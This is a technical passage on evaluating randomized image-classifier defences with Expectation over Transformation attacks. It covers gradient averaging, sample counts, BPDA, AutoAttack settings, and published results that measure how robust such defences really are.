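The second condition concerns continuous randomness, such as Gaussian noise, where the average is an integral and not a finite sum. For a single pixel x and a small change h,

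$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[L(x+h,r)]-\mathbb{E}[L(x,r)]}{h} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{L(x+h,r)-L(x,r)}{h}\right].$$

As h shrinks to zero, the left side becomes the slope of the expected loss. The right side becomes the average slope only if the limit can move inside the average. It can if, for small h, the absolute value of the ratio inside the brackets is at most some K(r) with a finite average. Networks built from continuous functions usually meet this condition, but a loss that jumps does not.

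The staircase loss from the discussion of shattered gradients shows what goes wrong. Suppose a defence first adds a random s between 0 and 0.1 to the pixel, with all values equally likely, so that

$$L(x,s)=\frac{\lfloor 10(x+s)\rfloor}{10}.$$

At x = 0.55, half of the draws give a loss of 0.5 and half give 0.6, so the average is 0.55. At x = 0.57, the average is 0.57. The randomness smooths the staircase, so the expected loss is exactly x and has slope 1 everywhere. But the slope on each draw is still zero, so EOT, which averages the gradients of individual draws, gives a gradient of zero however many samples the attacker takes.

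### When the image changes the odds

The third condition is that the distribution of the random values does not depend on x. Random resizing satisfies it, because the code picks a size without using the image. A defence that drops neurons with probabilities based on their activations violates it, because changing the image changes the activations and therefore the probabilities.

Write p(r | x) for the probability of drawing r when the input is x. The product rule now gives two terms:

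$$\nabla_x \sum_r p(r\mid x)\,L(x,r) = \sum_r p(r\mid x)\,\nabla_x L(x,r) + \sum_r L(x,r)\,\nabla_x p(r\mid x).$$

Since ∇p equals p∇log p, this is the same as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_x L(x,r)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[L(x,r)\,\nabla_x \log p(r\mid x)\right].$$

Ordinary EOT computes the first term. The second term accounts for the attacker's ability to make harmful draws more frequent. Standard software omits this second term because it treats the dropped neurons as fixed during the backward pass.

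The missing term can reverse the direction of the attack. Suppose the defence drops a certain neuron with probability x, and the loss is 3 − x when it drops the neuron and 1 − x when it keeps it. The slope is −1 on every draw, so EOT lowers x. But the expected loss is

$$x(3-x)+(1-x)(1-x)=1+x,$$

which rises with slope 1. The attacker should raise x, because that makes the costly draw more likely, and this effect contributes +2 to the slope. Taking more samples would not reveal the mistake, since every sample agrees.

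An attacker who knows p(r | x) can also estimate the second term by sampling, but the estimate is noisy. At x = 0.5, the quantity inside the second average is 5 when the neuron drops and −1 when it stays. The average is 2, which is correct, but every individual draw is off by 3.

Some dependence on the image is harmless. If a defence adds noise whose strength σ(x) varies smoothly with the image, the attacker can write the noise as σ(x)s, where s comes from a fixed distribution. The dependence is then part of the transformation, so the ordinary gradient includes it. The same rewriting does not help with a dropped neuron, because a small change in x can switch the neuron on or off and make the loss jump. This breaks the second condition instead of the third.

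In practice, the simpler attack may be good enough. Athalye and colleagues broke the neuron-dropping defence by moving in the direction of the sum of ten ordinary gradients, with no term for the changing probabilities. If such an attack fails on another defence of this kind, however, the evaluator should suspect the missing term before concluding that the model is robust.

### The attack line by line

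Combined with PGD, EOT needs only one change to each step. Kim (2020), in *Torchattacks*, a report on a library of attacks, writes the update with m random draws, which becomes

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_x L(x^{t},r_i)\right)\right).$$

Here t counts the steps, as it did for plain PGD. The full procedure is:

1. Start from the original image or from a random point within the bound.
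2. Draw m fresh sets of random values, $r_1$ to $r_m$, from the defence's own distribution.
3. For each set, run the current image forwards through the whole defended model to get a loss, then backwards to get the gradient with respect to the image before any transformation.
4. Average the m gradients.
5. Move every pixel value by α in the direction of the sign of the average.
6. Project the result back into the allowed bound.
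7. Repeat lines 2 to 6 for k steps.
8. Classify the finished image several times with new random values, and score it under the chosen rule.

The average in line 4 has to come before the sign in line 5. In the earlier example of stochastic gradients, the slopes of 6 and −4 average to 1, so the attacker moves up. Their signs, +1 and −1, average to zero, which gives the attacker no direction to move in. Dividing by m makes no difference to an attack that uses only the sign, so a sum works as well as a mean.

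Line 2 can go wrong in code because evaluators often run m copies of the image through the model in one batch to save time. If the defence draws random values once for the whole batch instead of once for each copy, all m gradients will be identical and the attack will be plain PGD with m times the computation. Evaluators can catch this by computing the loss on a batch of copies of the same image and checking that the values differ.

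Library examples are not recommended settings either. Kim's sample command for this attack takes ten draws per step but only two steps, each half the size of the bound. It shows how to call the function, but two steps leave the attack almost no chance to correct its direction.

### Losses, probabilities or scores

The attacker can also choose which quantity to average. The 2017 objective and the update above average log-probabilities, which amounts to averaging losses. The identity in the 2018 paper instead averages f(t(x)), where f gives probabilities. The attacker can also average the logits, the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. These three choices can produce updates in different directions.

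Take a model with two classes, and let the margin z be the score of the correct class minus the score of the wrong one. The model is right when z is positive, and it gives the correct class a probability of

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose the attacker takes two draws. On draw A the margin is 2, so the model is right, with p = 0.88 and a loss of 0.13. On draw B the margin is −3, so the model is already wrong, with p = 0.05 and a loss of 3.05. Raising a certain pixel by one level lowers the margin on A by 3 and raises the margin on B by 1.

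| Quantity averaged | Average | Weight on A | Weight on B | Attack moves the pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.59 | 11% | 89% | Down |
| Probability of the correct class | 0.46 | 70% | 30% | Up |
| Margin | −0.5 | 50% | 50% | Up |

The weight on each draw is how much its margin counts towards the gradient. Averaging the loss gives each draw a weight proportional to 1 − p, which is largest where the model is most wrong. Averaging the probability gives a weight proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest where the model is undecided. Averaging the margin gives every draw the same weight.

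Raising the pixel by one level changes the margins to −1 on A and −2 on B, so the model is wrong on both draws. Lowering it changes them to 5 and −4, so the model is still right on A and even more wrong on B. Averaging the loss leads the attack to lower the pixel, which increases the loss on B even though the model was already wrong there.

With other margins, averaging the loss works better than averaging the margin. If the margins are 10 and 0.5 and the pixel has the same effects as before, averaging the margins again moves the pixel up. One step gives 7 and 1.5, and the model is still right on both draws. Averaging the loss gives almost no weight to the first draw, whose margin is too large to overcome, and moves the pixel down. This changes the second margin to −0.5 and produces an error. The average margin does worse here because it counts a very confident draw as much as one near the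 boundary.

Most attack code averages the loss, and there is a practical argument for it. Croce and Hein point out that raising the usual loss keeps lowering the model's confidence in the correct class even after the image is misclassified. This helps against a random model, because an image that is only just misclassified on one draw may be classified correctly on the next. In their tests on randomized defences, this loss did slightly better than an alternative based on differences between scores. They did not compare ways of averaging, so an evaluator whose attack has stalled has good reason to try the other two.

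### Fresh and fixed draws

The attacker could also draw the random values once and reuse them at every step. The loss then changes only when the image does, as in an ordinary attack. The resizing defence's designers tested it this way, with 21 fixed arrangements. Athalye and colleagues found that the attack overfitted to those arrangements, so the altered image was less effective on others.

Drawing new random transformations at each step keeps the attack from fitting the image to one particular set. An attack with 100 steps and 20 samples per step uses 2,000 draws in total but processes only 20 at each step. Changes that help on only a few unusual draws tend to cancel out over the following steps, while changes that help on most draws accumulate. The new draws also make the measured loss fluctuate from step to step, which makes it harder to tell whether the attack is still improving.

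When new draws are slow to compute, an attack can reuse some draws from the previous step and replace the rest. In the experiments with solid objects, computing a new pose took so long that Athalye and colleagues reused up to 80% of each batch of 40 poses and added at least eight new ones at every step. Over 100 steps, this would still cover at least 832 different poses.

Fixing the random draws is still useful for diagnosing why an attack fails. If PGD cannot break the model even with one fixed set of random values, something besides randomness is stopping it.

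### Adding BPDA

When part of a random defence has no usable gradient, the attacker combines EOT with BPDA. For each draw, the attacker uses BPDA's smooth substitute in the backward pass of line 3, then averages the gradients as before. On the noisy staircase above, a substitute with slope 1 replaces every zero slope with 1, so the average becomes the correct slope of the expected loss.

Athalye and colleagues needed this combination for the patch-based defence and for a second one, which discards random pixels and fills them in by smoothing the image. The combined attack reduced accuracy to 0% even against the strongest input transformation they examined, at the smallest perturbation the defence's designers had considered.

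The substitute should replace only the part of the defence that lacks a useful gradient. Suppose a defence shifts the image by a random amount and then compresses it. The identity function can reasonably stand in for the compression but not for the shift, because it would assign each gradient value to the wrong pixel. The attacker should differentiate through the shift and use the substitute only for the compression. Averaging reduces errors that vary randomly between draws, but an error that the substitute makes in the same direction every time remains however large m is.

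### What the averaging costs

An attack with k steps and m samples per step needs k × m forward and backward passes for each image. With 100 steps and 20 samples, that is 2,000 passes, compared with 100 for plain PGD. Running the attack from five random starting points raises the total to 10,000. The m passes within a step are independent, so a large enough processor can run them at the same time, but the steps must run in sequence.

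This much computation affects how thoroughly people test. Croce and Hein used the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images for most of their randomized models, but only 1,000 for the defence ME-Net because it was too slow. With a fixed amount of compute, the evaluator also has to choose between more samples per step and more steps. A step based on too few samples may go the wrong way, while an attack with too few steps may stop before it reaches an adversarial example.

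### AutoAttack's version for random models

Many evaluators avoid these choices by using AutoAttack, whose standard version was designed for models without randomness. Croce and Hein modified it to test randomized models in their original paper. The two Auto-PGD attacks averaged 20 gradients at each point. They left out FAB, which looks for the smallest successful change, because it returns images so close to the boundary that a new random draw can easily undo the error. They kept Square Attack, the query attack, but accepted a change only if it improved the average loss over 20 predictions, and they cut its length from 5,000 iterations to 1,000 to save time.

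The results were lower than the published accuracy for all nine combinations of model and bound, by more than ten percentage points in seven. But only three of the nine involved averaged gradients. The other six concerned one family of models in which randomness had little influence, so the team attacked a single version without averaging and reused its adversarial examples on the rest. The three results that do bear on EOT are still substantial:

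| Defence (CIFAR-10, bound 8/255) | Published accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack with EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of randomized networks | 51.5% | 45.6% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 52.8% | 26.3% |
| ME-Net alone | 40.8% | 18.2% |

The downloadable version is narrower than the one in the paper. Croce and Hein (2020), in *AutoAttack*, the package's public code repository, list two attacks for random models. Both use Auto-PGD with 20 EOT samples per step and no restarts, one with the usual loss and the other with the loss based on score differences. In both, any wrong label counts as success. These settings were still in place when the repository last changed, in May 2024. If the first attack fails on an image, the two attacks together need up to 4,000 gradient computations for that image, at 100 steps each.

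This version has no query attack. On the ensemble in the table, the averaged Square Attack left 78.6% accuracy, against 48.8% for the better of the two gradient attacks, so omitting it would have made little difference there. But if a defence has useless gradients as well as randomness, both remaining attacks will fail for the same reason, and the package has no other attack that could show the defence is still vulnerable. An evaluator should therefore add a query attack separately.

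AutoAttack's version for randomized defences also has to be selected by the user. The standard version takes a single gradient per step, so against a random defence it has the problem that EOT is meant to solve. Since 2021, AutoAttack has automatically checked for models that may not suit the standard version, but other libraries leave the choice of settings to the user. In Torchattacks, for example, Auto-PGD uses one EOT sample by default, so it does no averaging unless the user changes that setting. It also defaults to ten steps, while AutoAttack uses 100.

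Another weakness of the package, which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AutoAttackFix*, is that it classifies each candidate image only once to decide whether an attack has worked. Suppose the first attack produces an image that the model misclassifies in 10% of draws, and the single check happens to be one of them. The package records a success and never runs the second attack, which might have found an image misclassified in 90% of draws. The original paper avoided this by classifying each candidate five times and keeping the one misclassified most often. Liu and colleagues restored a similar rule with 20 classifications and report that it raised the success rate by up to ten percentage points.

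The single check can also make a defence look worse than it is. If the model classifies an image correctly in 80% of draws whatever the attacker does, it will be right on two checks in a row only 64% of the time. The accuracy the package prints can therefore differ from the accuracy on the images it saves, so an evaluator should reclassify the saved images many times before reporting a figure.

Even with EOT switched on, AutoAttack may not be the strongest available attack. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) tested defences that apply random image transformations, on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. AutoAttack did much worse than a basic EOT attack on both datasets. The comparison used the standard version of AutoAttack with ten EOT samples added. The version for random models, which uses 20, might have performed differently.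 Auto-PGD's step-size rule may weaken both versions, because it depends on whether the loss has been rising, and with a random model the loss can appear to rise because of a few lucky draws.

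## How many samples the average needs

An attacker who averages over m random draws gets only an estimate of the gradient of the expected loss. A larger m gives a better estimate but takes more computation, and published attacks use from five to thousands of draws per step. Using too few draws can make a weak defence look strong.

### Sampling error in the gradient

Suppose that one pixel's gradient varies from draw to draw with a normal distribution, a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. The attacker should raise the pixel, but on any single draw the noise is about ten times as large as the signal. Averaging m independent draws keeps the mean at 0.1 and divides the standard deviation by √m. The average therefore has the right sign with probability

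$$\Phi\left(0.1\sqrt{m}\right),$$

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z.

| Draws (m) | Chance of the right sign | Share of the best possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 8% |
| 10 | 62% | 25% |
| 100 | 84% | 68% |
| 271 | 95% | 90% |

The last column compares the average rise in the loss with the rise from a step that gets every sign right. If every value in an image behaved like this pixel, a step based on one draw would move 54% of the values the right way and 46% the wrong way, for a net gain of 8%. An attack can therefore make progress even when its signs look almost random.

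The number of draws the attacker needs depends on the noise relative to the mean. If the noise doubles, the attacker needs four times as many draws for the same accuracy. This ratio differs from pixel to pixel in a real image. If the noise is similar across pixels, those with the largest average gradients need the fewest draws. These pixels also affect the loss most, so the attacker doesn't have to get every sign right.

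### How small steps average the noise

PGD without EOT uses one draw per step, but it also averages over many steps. If the steps are so small that the gradient barely changes, the pixel's final position depends on how many steps went up and how many went down. In the example, each step has a 54% chance of going up. After 101 steps, the ups outnumber the downs about 79% of the time, which is close to the 84% chance that a single step using 100 draws goes up.

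The step size determines how much of the noise remains. Suppose the bound is 8, so that the best position for the pixel is +8, and the attack runs for a very long time. The pixel's average position is then:

| Step size | 1 draw per step | 10 draws per step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 6.5 |
| 0.5 | 5.2 | 7.2 |

With a step size of 4, two wrong moves take the pixel from the edge of the bound back to its original value, so its position reflects only the last few draws. With a step size of 0.5, the same change takes 16 wrong moves. But progress is also slower at that step size, and with one draw per step, the pixel needs about 200 steps on average to move a distance of 8.

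Taking many small PGD steps with one draw each averages the signs of the gradients and discards their sizes. If a pixel's slope is −1 in 80% of draws and +9 in the other 20%, the average slope is +1, so the attacker should raise the pixel. But PGD with one draw per step lowers it 80% of the time, however small the steps are. The average of 20 draws is positive about 79% of the time. Small steps can replace EOT only when most draws have the same sign as the average.

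### Breaking randomized defences without EOT

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, tested how often attackers need EOT. They began with a defence that rotates each image by a random angle between −90 and 90 degrees. On 1,000 ImageNet images with a bound of 8/255, PGD succeeded 100% of the time, both with ten steps of five draws each and with 50 steps of one draw each. When the attack had to produce a chosen wrong label, both versions succeeded on 99.0% of images.

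For a fair comparison, both attacks used the same total number of gradient computations, k × m = 50. According to the paper's appendix, this total reflects the running time only when the processor cannot run a step's draws in parallel.

Gao and colleagues then took five published attacks that had used EOT, cut the number of draws to one, and changed the number of steps or the step size where necessary:

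| Defence | Steps × draws with EOT | Success | Steps without EOT | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Random dropping of neurons | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Discontinuous activations | 100 × 1,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Noise-based detector | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

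Attacks on random resizing worked as well with 200 gradients per image as with 30,000. Gao and colleagues conclude that most such defences have too little randomness to stop an ordinary attack, since PGD already averages gradients over its steps.

The table supports a narrower claim than that. Only cropping and resizing change the image at random before classification. The defence with discontinuous activations has no randomness, and the original attackers added noise to smooth its loss. The budgets match only in the last row, where removing EOT weakened the attack by 3.9 percentage points. The other rows show that EOT was unnecessary but not that it was inefficient, because the original attackers may have used far more draws than they needed.

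EOT did help against stronger noise. Randomized smoothing classifies many copies of an image, each with Gaussian noise added, and takes a majority vote. Gao and colleagues tested it with a noise level of 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, about 16 times the attacker's bound of 8/255. They gave a targeted attack 1,000 gradients per image. It succeeded on 40.3% of images when it took 100 steps and averaged ten draws at each step, and on 34.8% when it took 1,000 steps with one draw each. With weaker noise, plain PGD did well if it ran for enough steps.

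The best step size changed with the number of draws. Against randomized smoothing, plain PGD worked better with small steps and EOT with larger ones. An evaluator who compares the two at a single step size may therefore underestimate one of them. On the discontinuous defence, the two attacks made almost the same progress per gradient once each had a suitable step size.

### Why strong randomness is hard to keep

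A defender could respond by adding more randomness, but an ordinary classifier makes many mistakes on heavily altered images. The usual remedy is to train it on images that have gone through the same random changes, until its answers no longer depend on them. Gao and colleagues call this property invariance and write it as

$$F(t_\theta(x)) = F(x) \quad\text{for every } \theta \text{ and } x,$$

where F is the classifier and $t_\theta$ the transformation with random values θ. If this held exactly, the defended model would give the same answers as the undefended one, and the defence would do nothing.

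"On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses" proves a trade-off between robustness and invariance in a simple setting. Each input is a single number x, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 centred on its label, +1 or −1. The classifier returns the sign of x, and the attacker may move x by up to 1. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 to x before classification. The defender can then refit the classifier by moving its boundary from 0 to 1, and take a majority vote over many draws of the random number.

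| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Correct answers that survive the attack | Surviving answers as a share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Random number added | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Boundary refitted | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Majority vote added | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the third column, which counts only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. By that measure, the defence helps at first, but the benefit disappears as the defender restores accuracy. The last column, which follows from the other two, shows no benefit at any stage. The third column shows an early benefit because the random number made the model wrong on some inputs that the attacker would have broken anyway, which removed them from the count. With a smaller bound of 0.5, adding the random number reduces the share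 of all inputs that survive from 69% for the undefended classifier to 61%.

The experiments on real images show a similar pattern. On CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues added Gaussian noise to a model's input before and after training it on noisy images. They ran a targeted attack with 100 steps and 20 draws per step.

| Noise level | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after | Attack success before training | Attack success after |
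|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4% | 83.6% | 52.1% | 63.1% |
| 0.25 | 14.7% | 77.9% | 1.1% | 29.5% |
| 0.50 | 12.3% | 71.1% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
| 1.00 | 10.1% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 12.3% |

Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, so at high noise the untrained models were hardly classifying. An attacker can't easily push such a model towards a chosen label, but the model is of no use to the defender either. After training, the attack still succeeded less often at higher noise levels. Part of that may be real robustness gained by giving up accuracy, or 2,000 gradients may have been too few for so much noise, and the table doesn't show which.

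On Imagenette, with up to six random transformations in place of noise, training on the transformations raised accuracy above 90%. It also raised the success rate of an attack without EOT to nearly 100%. Training on the random changes probably makes the gradients from different draws more similar, so an attacker would need fewer draws. Consistent with this, attacks on models trained with more noise produced smoother perturbations, even with one draw per step.

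### The Barrage of Random Transforms

Raff and colleagues proposed the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) in 2019 in an attempt to use more randomness. BaRT picks several transformations from a large pool, such as blurs, crops, colour changes and added noise, and applies them in random order with random strengths. Some of these transformations have no usable gradient. Raff and colleagues attacked BaRT with EOT and BPDA, replacing each transformation in the backward pass with a small neural network trained to imitate it.

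In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner tested how good those substitutes were. They rebuilt BaRT because its creators could not release the code or trained models. Each attack used 40 PGD steps with EOT on Imagenette, under a bound of 16/255.

| Gradient used for the transformations | Accuracy, all 26 transformations | Accuracy, the 21 differentiable ones |
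|---|---|---|
| Trained substitutes for most | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity function | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact where available, trained substitute elsewhere | 25.2% | – |
| Exact | – | 26.1% |

The trained substitutes did worse than the identity function, which ignores the transformations in the backward pass. This was partly because of errors that more draws would not have corrected. Each output pixel of a substitute network depended only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, whereas a crop can move part of a 224-pixel image much further. The networks were also trained on unaltered images, but during an attack most of them received images that other transformations had already changed.

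Sitawarin and colleagues built the strongest defence of this kind they could, using 33 differentiable transformations and an automatic search for the best settings. The defence classified 89.0% of unaltered Imagenette images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 70.8% under the basic EOT attack and to 6.3% under the team's own attack.

The new attack differed from the basic one in three ways:

- It averaged the network's raw scores over the draws and then raised the gap between the best wrong class and the correct one, instead of averaging losses.
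- It changed the backward pass through the network's blocks. In a residual network, each block adds a correction to its input, so the gradient can return through the correction or go straight past it. The attack halved the part that came through the correction.
- It used momentum, which carries gradients over from earlier steps.

With the first two changes and no momentum, accuracy fell to 51%. With momentum alone, it fell to 23%, and more slowly. All these attacks averaged ten draws per step, so the differences came from how they used the draws. AutoAttack's version for random models uses 20 draws, but accuracy was still 88.6% when the team reclassified its images, almost the same as with no attack.

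Sitawarin and colleagues explain the improvement by the variance of the gradient, meaning how widely it spreads from draw to draw. The stronger loss functions gave gradients with less variance. They cite a bound from optimization theory: if σ is the spread of the gradient estimate, the error after T steps is at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

Averaging m draws divides σ by √m and turns the last term into σ/√(mT). That term depends only on the total number of gradients, mT, so the split of a fixed budget between steps and draws doesn't affect it. The term 1/T shrinks as T grows, so the theory favours more steps with fewer draws each. This agrees with the successful attacks without EOT, but not with the result on randomized smoothing, where ten draws per step did better. The theory assumes a loss with a single peak and a well-chosen step size, and this version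 of it ignores the sign function in PGD.

The improvement was also much smaller on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 33.8% under the basic attack and 29.9% under the new one. An evaluator can't assume that the basic attack is either good enough or useless against every defence in a family.

### Reusing draws through momentum

Momentum lets an attacker benefit from old draws without computing new gradients. Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, combined it with EOT in an attack called MIME. At each step the attack updates a running direction g:

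$$g^{t} = \gamma\, g^{t-1} + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_x L(x^{t}, r_i).$$

The attack then moves along g instead of the newest average. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old gradients lose weight. With γ = 0.5, as in MIME, the previous step counts half as much as the current one, the step before that a quarter, and so on.

If the true gradient stayed the same from step to step, these weights would multiply the effective number of draws by

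$$\frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

For γ = 0.5 the factor is 3, so ten new draws per step would be worth 30. In the one-pixel example, this raises the chance of getting the right sign from 62% to 71%. For γ = 0.9 the factor is 19 and the chance is 92%. But the true gradient changes as the image moves, so a high γ can keep the attack moving in an outdated direction. Sitawarin and colleagues found that the best γ differed between datasets and sets of transformations. Their attack avoids choosing a single γ by using several values at once and averaging the resulting directions.

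MIME reduced BaRT's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 3.4% with one transformation per image, 15.0% with five and 43.5% with ten. It did better than Auto-PGD and a momentum attack without EOT, but it used 100 gradients per image to their 20 and 10, so we can't tell from this comparison how much momentum contributed. The fall from 51% to 6% in Sitawarin and colleagues' tests is better evidence, because momentum was the only change.

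The 43.5% may also be too high. MIME took ten steps of 0.0031 within a bound of 0.031, so a pixel could reach the bound only if every step moved it in the same direction. Against ten random transformations, some steps will almost certainly go the wrong way, and the attack had no extra steps to correct for them.

### Reading a sweep over m

The usual way to check m is to repeat the attack with more draws and see whether accuracy falls. Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, did this for a defence that passes each image through one of four small learned filters, chosen at random, and then through an ordinary classifier. They trained the filters to have gradients that point in different directions, so that averaging would help an attacker less. For this check, the classifier was a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and the images came from ImageNet.

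| Bound | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws | Fall from 10 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 81.96% | 77.20% | 76.14% | 1.06 points |
| 2/255 | 74.55% | 64.50% | 60.79% | 3.71 points |
| 4/255 | 57.62% | 44.39% | 38.57% | 5.82 points |
| 8/255 | 37.51% | 24.81% | 18.47% | 6.34 points |

At 1/255 the accuracy has nearly stopped falling. At 8/255 it fell by 12.70 points between 5 and 10 draws and by 6.34 between 10 and 20. The 18.47% accuracy at 20 draws is therefore only an upper bound, and probably a loose one. If each further doubling of the number of draws halved the drop again, accuracy would settle at around 12%, but two drops are too few to establish a pattern. The evaluator has to run the attack with 40 and 80 draws to find out.

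The sweep also affects how to read the main results. Guesmi and Shafique report 56.74% accuracy for this model under EOT at 4/255, and 64.17% under EOT combined with BPDA, which used five draws per step. With 20 draws the accuracy was 38.57%. The filters are differentiable, so replacing their gradients with the identity function in BPDA only weakened the attack, and the higher accuracy does not indicate extra robustness.

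Random draws are an inefficient way to compute the average for this defence. If the choice of filter is the only randomness and all four are equally likely, the attacker can get the exact average at each step from four gradients, one through each filter. Five random draws include all four filters only 23% of the time, ten draws 78% and twenty draws 99%. An evaluator should therefore count the possible random values before choosing m.

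Guesmi and Shafique also checked for gradient masking. The gradients were neither tiny nor enormous, they matched the measured changes in the loss, and a plot of the loss averaged over 128 draws was smooth. None of these checks could reveal that five draws per step were too few, because the plot showed the expected loss accurately but each step of the attack used a much noisier estimate of it.

Doubling m, the number of samples averaged at each step, also doubles the computation if the number of steps stays the same. The evaluator should therefore compare the result with an attack that keeps the old m and takes twice as many smaller steps. If neither change lowers accuracy further, sampling error is probably not limiting the attack. Accuracy that stays flat as m grows is weak evidence of this if the attack takes too few steps. Sitawarin and colleagues' attack needed more than 1,000 steps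 before accuracy began to level off.

### Whether the cost of averaging is a form of protection

Gao and colleagues say it is commonly believed that randomness protects a model by making adversarial examples take more work to find. *MOAT* (Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument, that layers of transformations make adaptive attacks harder to construct, but its defence addresses a different threat. Some vision transformers save computation by discarding unimportant parts of an image, and an attacker can alter the image so that the model keeps them. The defence resizes the image by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1, smooths it with a filter and compresses it. On one model, the attack cancelled 60.6% of the computation savings without the defence and 7.5% with it.

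Resizing is the only random part, and averaging over it would add limited computation. For a 224-pixel image, the resizing factor allows about 45 whole-pixel sizes. An attacker could compute a gradient for every size at each of the 500 steps in the tested attack, for a total of 22,500 gradients. That is fewer than the 30,000 in the original EOT attack on random resizing and padding. The attacker would separately need BPDA to handle the compression.

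Athalye and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that a slower attack does not make a model more robust, which also counts against the general argument. Even the extra computation is limited, because the number of draws needed grows only with the square of the noise. To make an attacker compute 100 times as many gradients, the defender needs about ten times as much noise, which soon damages the model's own accuracy. By comparison, each extra bit in a cipher's key doubles the work of trying every key.

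The number of queries matters more when the attacker cannot see inside the model and has to pay for each query or risks detection. In the blog post *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, Gao and colleagues accept that randomness makes attacks harder for someone who can make only a few queries. They found no evidence that random changes to the input protect a model against a white-box attacker, who can do the averaging on their own computer before submitting an image.

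The extra computation also slows people trying to measure or improve the defence. Gao and colleagues needed several hours to attack a single batch of eight CIFAR-10 images protected by a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model. A real attacker may need only one success, but an evaluator needs results for hundreds of images. Adversarial training takes even more computation because it needs new adversarial examples throughout training. Sitawarin and colleagues could run only 50 attack steps per example when they adversarially trained their random-transformation defence. Its accuracy under attack rose only from 6.3% to 8.7% on Imagenette. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 29.9% to 41.3%, still below the 45.3% and 46.9% of two adversarially trained models that used no randomness.

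## What an EOT result can and cannot prove

Evaluators usually run EOT alongside plain PGD and compare the results. If PGD fails and EOT succeeds, noisy gradients may have made the defence look robust, as evaluators conclude, but they need another experiment to support that conclusion. If EOT does no better than PGD, the defence may still mask its gradients, although evaluators conclude that it does not.

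### When PGD fails and EOT succeeds

The argument that noise caused the apparent robustness has four premises:

1. PGD with one draw per step leaves the defence with high accuracy.
2. EOT, on the same model and with the same bound, leaves it with low accuracy.
3. The images that EOT found stay within the bound, and the model misclassifies them on fresh random draws.
4. The two attacks differed only in the averaging.

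Premises 2 and 3 are enough to refute a claim of robustness, regardless of how PGD performed. The claim about the cause also needs premise 4, which is usually false because EOT computes many more gradients than PGD. The extra computation might have broken the defence without any averaging.

A fair comparison gives both attacks the same number of gradients, each with a suitable step size:

| Attack | Steps | Draws per step | Gradients |
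|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Long PGD | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 |
| EOT | 100 | 20 | 2,000 |

Suppose PGD leaves a model with 60% accuracy and EOT leaves it with 10%. If PGD still leaves 60% when run for more steps, extra computation doesn't explain the difference and the averaging probably does. If the longer run also leaves 10%, the original attack was too short, and averaging within each step was unnecessary.

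Even then, noise may be why the attack needed so many steps, since a long run of small steps also averages over draws. The evaluator can test this by fixing the random values, running the original 100 steps again and scoring the result with the same values. If the short attack now succeeds, noise probably made the long one necessary. This evidence is imperfect because fooling one fixed version of a model is easier than fooling most of its versions.

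Few published evaluations include such a control. Gao and colleagues included one in their test of randomized smoothing, where EOT beat PGD by 5.5 percentage points with the same number of gradients. Averaging helped in that test, but by much less than the gaps that evaluators often attribute to it.

### The attacks of 2018

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. None of the nine had a formal proof of its claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the team broke six of those completely and one partially. Three of the attacks used EOT.

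One of the three was on stochastic activation pruning, a defence that randomly drops neurons with probabilities based on their activations. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues refuted the claim of robustness with an iterative attack that combined ten draws at each step. The attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at ε = 0.015 and 0% at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255).

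The cause is less clear, because the new attack differed from the old one in three ways. It took many steps instead of one, averaged ten draws per step, and corrected a numerical fault. The backward pass had divided by numbers very close to zero, which produced enormous gradients. Averaging can make such a fault worse, because one enormous value dominates the mean. If a pixel's gradient explodes in 5% of draws, the fault spoils 5% of single gradients but 40% of ten-draw averages.

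Gao and colleagues broke a randomized defence on every image with 500 attack steps, each using a gradient from one sample of the randomness. Athalye and colleagues had earlier written that such a gradient is ineffective against this kind of defence, which may be true for a one-step attack. The original evaluation probably failed because it took only one step.

The attack on random resizing and padding reduced accuracy to 0.0% and made the model give the attacker's chosen wrong label for every image. The designers' own attack had reduced accuracy only to 32.8%, partly because it overfitted to 21 fixed arrangements.

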